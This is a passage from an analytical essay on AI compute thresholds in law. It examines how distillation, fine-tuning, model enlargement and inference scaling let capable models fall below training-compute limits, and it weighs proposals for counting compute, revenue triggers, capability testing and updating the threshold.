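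These comparisons control for parameter count but not for compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that developers who expect many users train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. By the usual formula, a model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute to train as one with 176 billion if it is trained on 22 times as many tokens. Hooker's figures are therefore strong evidence against a threshold in parameters and weaker evidence against one in compute.

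For a fixed architecture and training method, using less compute produces a weaker model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, therefore consider compute hard to circumvent, and they regard better algorithms as natural progress rather than evasion. That distinction is fair as far as intent goes, but a regulator who wants to know what models below the threshold can do has the same problem whether or not anyone meant to evade it.

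### Learning from another model

In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher's outputs. Kickstarting and reincarnation are related techniques for systems that learn by trial and error, and they use an already trained system to speed up the training of a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos collected these figures from earlier work:

| Model or technique | Reported reduction | Compared with |
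|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 40% smaller | Its teacher, BERT |
| TinyBERT | 7.5 times smaller | Its teacher, BERT |
| Orca | 10 times less compute | ChatGPT, one of its two teachers |
| MiniMA | 50 times less compute | Its teacher, LLaMA2-7B |
| The best distilled models in one comparison | 60% less compute | Undistilled models with the same performance |
| Kickstarting | 9.58 times fewer steps | Training from scratch to the same performance |
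| Reincarnation | 10 to 15 times less compute | Matching the earlier system's performance |

They conclude that reusing a model can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. Only the last three rows hold performance fixed, and the only distillation result among them is a 2.5-fold saving. A student ten times smaller than its teacher may perform worse. The underlying work dates from 2018 to 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what developers can save today.

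The savings also leave out the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the student 2 × 10²⁴, training both takes more compute than training the teacher alone. Distillation therefore saves compute only for someone who already has a teacher or would have trained one anyway.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its model DeepSeek-V3. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), the model's development relied heavily on distillation from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the reported figure left out the cost of training R1.

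The AI Act deals with part of this gap. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes synthetic data generation in cumulative training compute. But generating data takes far less compute than training the model that generates it. A teacher with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so generating a trillion tokens of training text takes 2 × 10²³. If training the teacher took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, generation accounts for only about 2% of the compute behind the student's data.

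### Training an existing model further

Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the original training compute, according to Heim and Koessler. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model that used about 200%. Fine-tuning can make a model much better at a particular kind of task, but it usually changes the model's general abilities little.

Pistillo and Villalobos tried to find the point at which further training amounts to building a more capable model. They used a published scaling law in which the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. The loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they looked for a fall of 2%, which is unlikely to be noise. The compute then has to grow by a factor of

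0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%. They rounded this to 15% and proposed that fine-tuning should count towards the American threshold only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. The federal order they had in mind is no longer in force, and the state laws count all fine-tuning.

The proposal would spare many people unnecessary accounting. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. But the derivation assumes that fine-tuning is more training of the same general kind as the original, while developers choose fine-tuning data for its effect on the model. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that drastically improved performance on various tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

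A 15% limit would also have excluded nearly every case that Heim and Koessler knew of. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuned with another 14% has used 1.026 × 10²⁶ in total, yet under this rule it would stay below 10²⁶. Pistillo and Villalobos write that the rule would bring in models that start at 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That doesn't follow, since such a model would need fine-tuning worth 5.7 times its original compute to reach the threshold.

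Developers can also add parameters to a trained model and continue training it. If they add them by duplicating units, the larger network can start out computing the same function as the original, and further training then changes and improves it. Published savings over training the large model from scratch range from 20% to 76%. In one experiment, the enlarged models needed about half the usual compute, and training the small starting model took only 1% of the total. Counting the compute from both stages doesn't solve the problem, because the total is still lower than for training from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest a lower threshold for enlarged models, at 5 × 10²⁵ or even 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the United States.

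### More computation per answer

A developer can leave the weights alone and let the model work longer on each question, either by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by producing many answers from which a program picks one. The model's function is unchanged, but the system as a whole solves more problems. The extra code can be only a few lines, such as a loop that tries a thousand times and keeps an answer that passes a check.

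Suppose a model solves a programming problem on 1% of its attempts, and a test can identify a correct solution. The chance of at least one success is 63% with 100 independent attempts and over 99.99% with 1,000. Without a reliable test, someone still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. Gains from repeated attempts therefore tend to be largest in mathematics and programming, and they level off when the model lacks an ability the problem requires.

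Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for converting this kind of computation, called inference compute, into training compute:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × extra orders of magnitude of inference

If a model whose pre-training (the large initial training run) took 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000, or 10⁴, times the usual computation per answer, it performs like one pre-trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) operations, or nearly 10²⁷. Earlier work gives a range of 0.5 to 1 for the 0.7, which puts the result between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸, so the rule gives only a very rough estimate.

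Pistillo and Villalobos estimate more conservatively that, for most abilities, 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute makes up for about 100 times less training compute, and then the gains stop. In mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. By these estimates, Ord's example is plausible for a programming task but not for most other tasks.

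Ord expected the plateaus to move, because laboratories were quickly getting better at using large amounts of inference. He noted that OpenAI had shown its reasoning model o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. He thought deep research, a product based on o3, might well outperform a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ operations while technically being below that threshold. Heim and Koessler, writing before the first of these reasoning models came out, had thought improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" several generations of larger ones. Ord's comparison is an estimate, but it casts doubt on that view for tasks that benefit from long reasoning.

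The extra computation must be repeated for every answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained efficiently with 10²⁴ operations needs around 10¹¹ operations per token, or 10¹⁴ for an answer of 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 times the usual amount, each answer takes 10¹⁸ operations, and a million answers use as much compute as the whole training run. Running the model this way is affordable for a few important questions but expensive for a service with millions of users.

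Ansari finds that the AI Act, the revoked federal order and the emerging British rules all leave out inference compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the excess inference compute into its training equivalent and add it to the training total. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10¹⁵ operations at inference instead of 10¹¹ would count as one trained with 10²⁶. But the conversion rate depends on the task, so the same model could be above the threshold for mathematics and below it for translation.

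Ord's more basic objection is that a training threshold singles out dangerous objects, while a threshold that includes inference depends on how somebody uses the object. The developer may not know this in advance, especially if others can download the weights. As a possible compromise, he suggests that the law cover every model above 10²⁶ operations of pre-training, and also models above a lower level, such as 10²⁴, if their developers have trained them to benefit from long reasoning. He admits that this is more complicated and less clear-cut. Training for long reasoning has become common since 2025, so the lower level might cover most of the models above it.

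Inference can also become part of training. Ord describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself using a search through possible moves, then trained its network to predict the stronger moves the search found. Repeating this moved ability from the search into the weights. A law that counts all operations in training includes the compute used for the search, but one that counts only the updates to the weights misses most of it.

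### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Hooker concludes that existing compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and choosing well would require predicting which abilities appear at which scale, which researchers have a poor record of doing. Scaling laws predict a model's loss fairly well, but they predict its performance on particular tasks much less reliably.

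Hooker also argues that operations measure work, not its result. Two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training. Requirements also differ between fields. The federal order had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences. One such model exceeded it by a factor of six without appearing much riskier than its predecessors. A general model with biological abilities was subject to the higher threshold if biological sequences made up less than half of its training data.

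Heim and Koessler accept much of this. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They reply that Hooker misjudges what the threshold is for. In their view, it should identify models that deserve a closer look, and the results of that look should determine what the developer has to do. They compare it to environmental rules in which a set concentration of a contaminant triggers a full risk assessment.

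Heim and Koessler favour compute partly because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can help to check it, reasons that also appear in California's law. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares most universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

How much a crude threshold matters depends on what the rule requires above it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that if developers only have to register a model, a mistake mainly means that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. A rule that bans certain uses of a model would require carefully weighing its benefits and drawbacks. The same paper calls compute and cost perhaps the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

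This excuse works less well when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the closer look never happens. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear there first. This supports using the threshold as an early warning. It doesn't show that later models with the same dangers will also be above the threshold, and the 8-month halving suggests that they won't.

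Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give companies another reason to use less compute. That is true, but companies already had a strong incentive, since halving a run of 10²⁶ operations saves $35 million at Heim and Koessler's prices even without a law.

Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Cohere used her essay in a policy paper, *The Limits of Thresholds*. The company had a commercial interest in the rules, though this doesn't affect whether the arguments are sound. The two sides' proposals are closer than their titles suggest, since Hooker also proposes sorting models into tiers, using a combination of measures and a moving threshold.

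### Counting everything a project used

Casper and colleagues would count all the compute that a developer spends on a project, including training a teacher model, preparing data and training versions it later discards. They criticise the guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which leave out discarded versions and repeated calculations. Heim and Koessler recommend following those guidelines and counting only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning adds little, that scaling laws describe pre-training alone, and that recounting after every modification would be a heavy burden.

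A law may apply only if the teacher's training compute is counted along with the student's. If a developer trains a teacher with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and a student with 2 × 10²⁴, the student alone is far below the European threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is above it.

One of the two exceptions Casper and colleagues make is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing illegal images from the training data, because counting it would discourage developers from doing it. Developers would have to justify each such exclusion in an itemised report that an auditor can check.

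The other exception covers open models and datasets that a developer gets for free, because their history is often impossible to reconstruct and everyone else can use them too. Under this exception, the student in the example counts as 1.1 × 10²⁵ if the developer trained the teacher but as roughly 2 × 10²⁴ if the developer downloaded an equally good one, even though the two students could have identical weights. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting resources that the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began.

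A full count also requires a rule for teachers that train several students. If one teacher trains ten students, adding its full compute to each student's total counts it ten times, while adding a tenth to each may leave all of them below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a simpler rule that gives a student the same duties as its teacher if the teacher is above the threshold. This rule doesn't apply when the teacher is just below the threshold. For those cases, they suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for any model that reuses another, which would treat a compute saving of "up to" ten times as if every developer achieved it.

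### Looking at the developer

Casper and colleagues mention that a law could apply to developers or families of related models instead of single models. If a company had one model above the threshold, the law would also cover that model's distilled and fine-tuned versions, and nobody would have to divide up the teacher's compute. However, the law would also cover some harmless small models, and it would still not cover students trained by other companies.

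Revenue is easy to audit, and distilling or quantising a model doesn't change it. A revenue threshold also protects small companies as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so a $70 million training run would cost $7 million after about seven years. But revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a team of six developed Orca.

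The American state laws impose their heavier duties only on developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds, so falling below either one is enough to avoid them. Casper and colleagues recommend separate triggers for compute and development cost, each sufficient by itself. Text written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while text generated by a model is cheap but takes compute, so a project can be large on one measure and small on the other. Separate triggers catch both kinds of project, but they also cover more developers, including some that are large on only one measure for reasons other than evasion.

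### Testing after the filter

In Heim and Koessler's scheme, models above the compute threshold undergo capability tests, and the results determine which safeguards the developer needs. The tests measure something much closer than compute to what legislators care about. They also let the regulator drop precautions for a large model that turns out to be harmless, much as the AI Act lets developers contest the presumption of systemic risk.

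The tests should cover the system that people will actually use, with fine-tuning and other enhancements. This makes them expensive, and their results are hard to interpret because they depend on how much inference compute is used. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on one attempt in a thousand. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success. A user who can check the results and makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed. So although a success proves that the system has the ability, a failure may only mean that the evaluator made too few attempts.

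Developers can also raise or lower a benchmark score without changing a model's abilities much, which is one reason Heim and Koessler don't want to use scores as the first filter. Testing also can't catch capable models below the compute threshold, because only models above it are tested. Regulators could test a sample of smaller models, which would at least show how often the threshold misses a capable one.

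### Moving the number

Nearly everyone in this debate wants regular updates, and Casper and colleagues suggest making them every three or six months. But which way should the number move? If the aim is to keep covering the same level of ability, it has to fall as algorithms improve. If the aim is to cover only the few largest models, it has to rise as developers use more compute. Starting from 10²⁶ operations and using the historical rates, the two aims diverge quickly:

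| Aim | Assumption | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability | Required compute halves every 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| Same position relative to the largest models | Largest runs double every 6 months | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

After two years, the results differ by a factor of 128. Heim and Koessler give reasons to lower the threshold, such as society adapting too slowly to what models can do, and reasons to raise it, such as models just above it proving harmless. Updating the threshold therefore involves deciding what the law is for, which can't be done with a formula.

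Hooker proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. The threshold would then keep up with the field without new legislation. But it would always select some models, no matter how safe they are, and developers couldn't know in advance where it would be set.

The result also depends on which releases count. Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, so the top 1% would be over 10,000 models. If people published another million small variants, the top 1% would grow by 10,000 even if no new large models were released. An index that includes test results could be calculated only after training, too late for any duty that applies before then.

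### What a developer can prove

Under a cap on file size, a developer can prove compliance by handing over the file. The regulator can't show in general that a model has no smaller version, because Kolmogorov complexity can't be proved to exceed a few thousand bits. The same limit applies to proving that no smaller program could do a task equally well, since printing a given string is itself a task. Such proofs are possible in special cases, such as random facts or networks with a single hidden layer, but not for a large language model.

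Compliance with a compute threshold is harder to prove. A reproducible training run, like the one for OPEN-1B, shows that a certain number of operations is enough to produce the weights, but not that the developer performed no others, for example to train a teacher model or to try out versions it later discarded. The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose would at least give auditors a list to check.

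*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for training thresholds to work. Advanced models must require large clusters of processors that somebody monitors, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. The second condition means that no dangerous model can be trained with less compute than the threshold. One counterexample would refute this, but no number of harmless small models can prove it. Chaitin's theorem doesn't apply because it concerns program length, not training compute, but there is also no known way to prove that a broad ability requires a given amount of training compute.

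This uncertainty is tolerable for a registration duty, because regulators can correct a badly chosen threshold after a surprising model appears. That correction could come too late for a hard cap meant to prevent dangerous models from existing.
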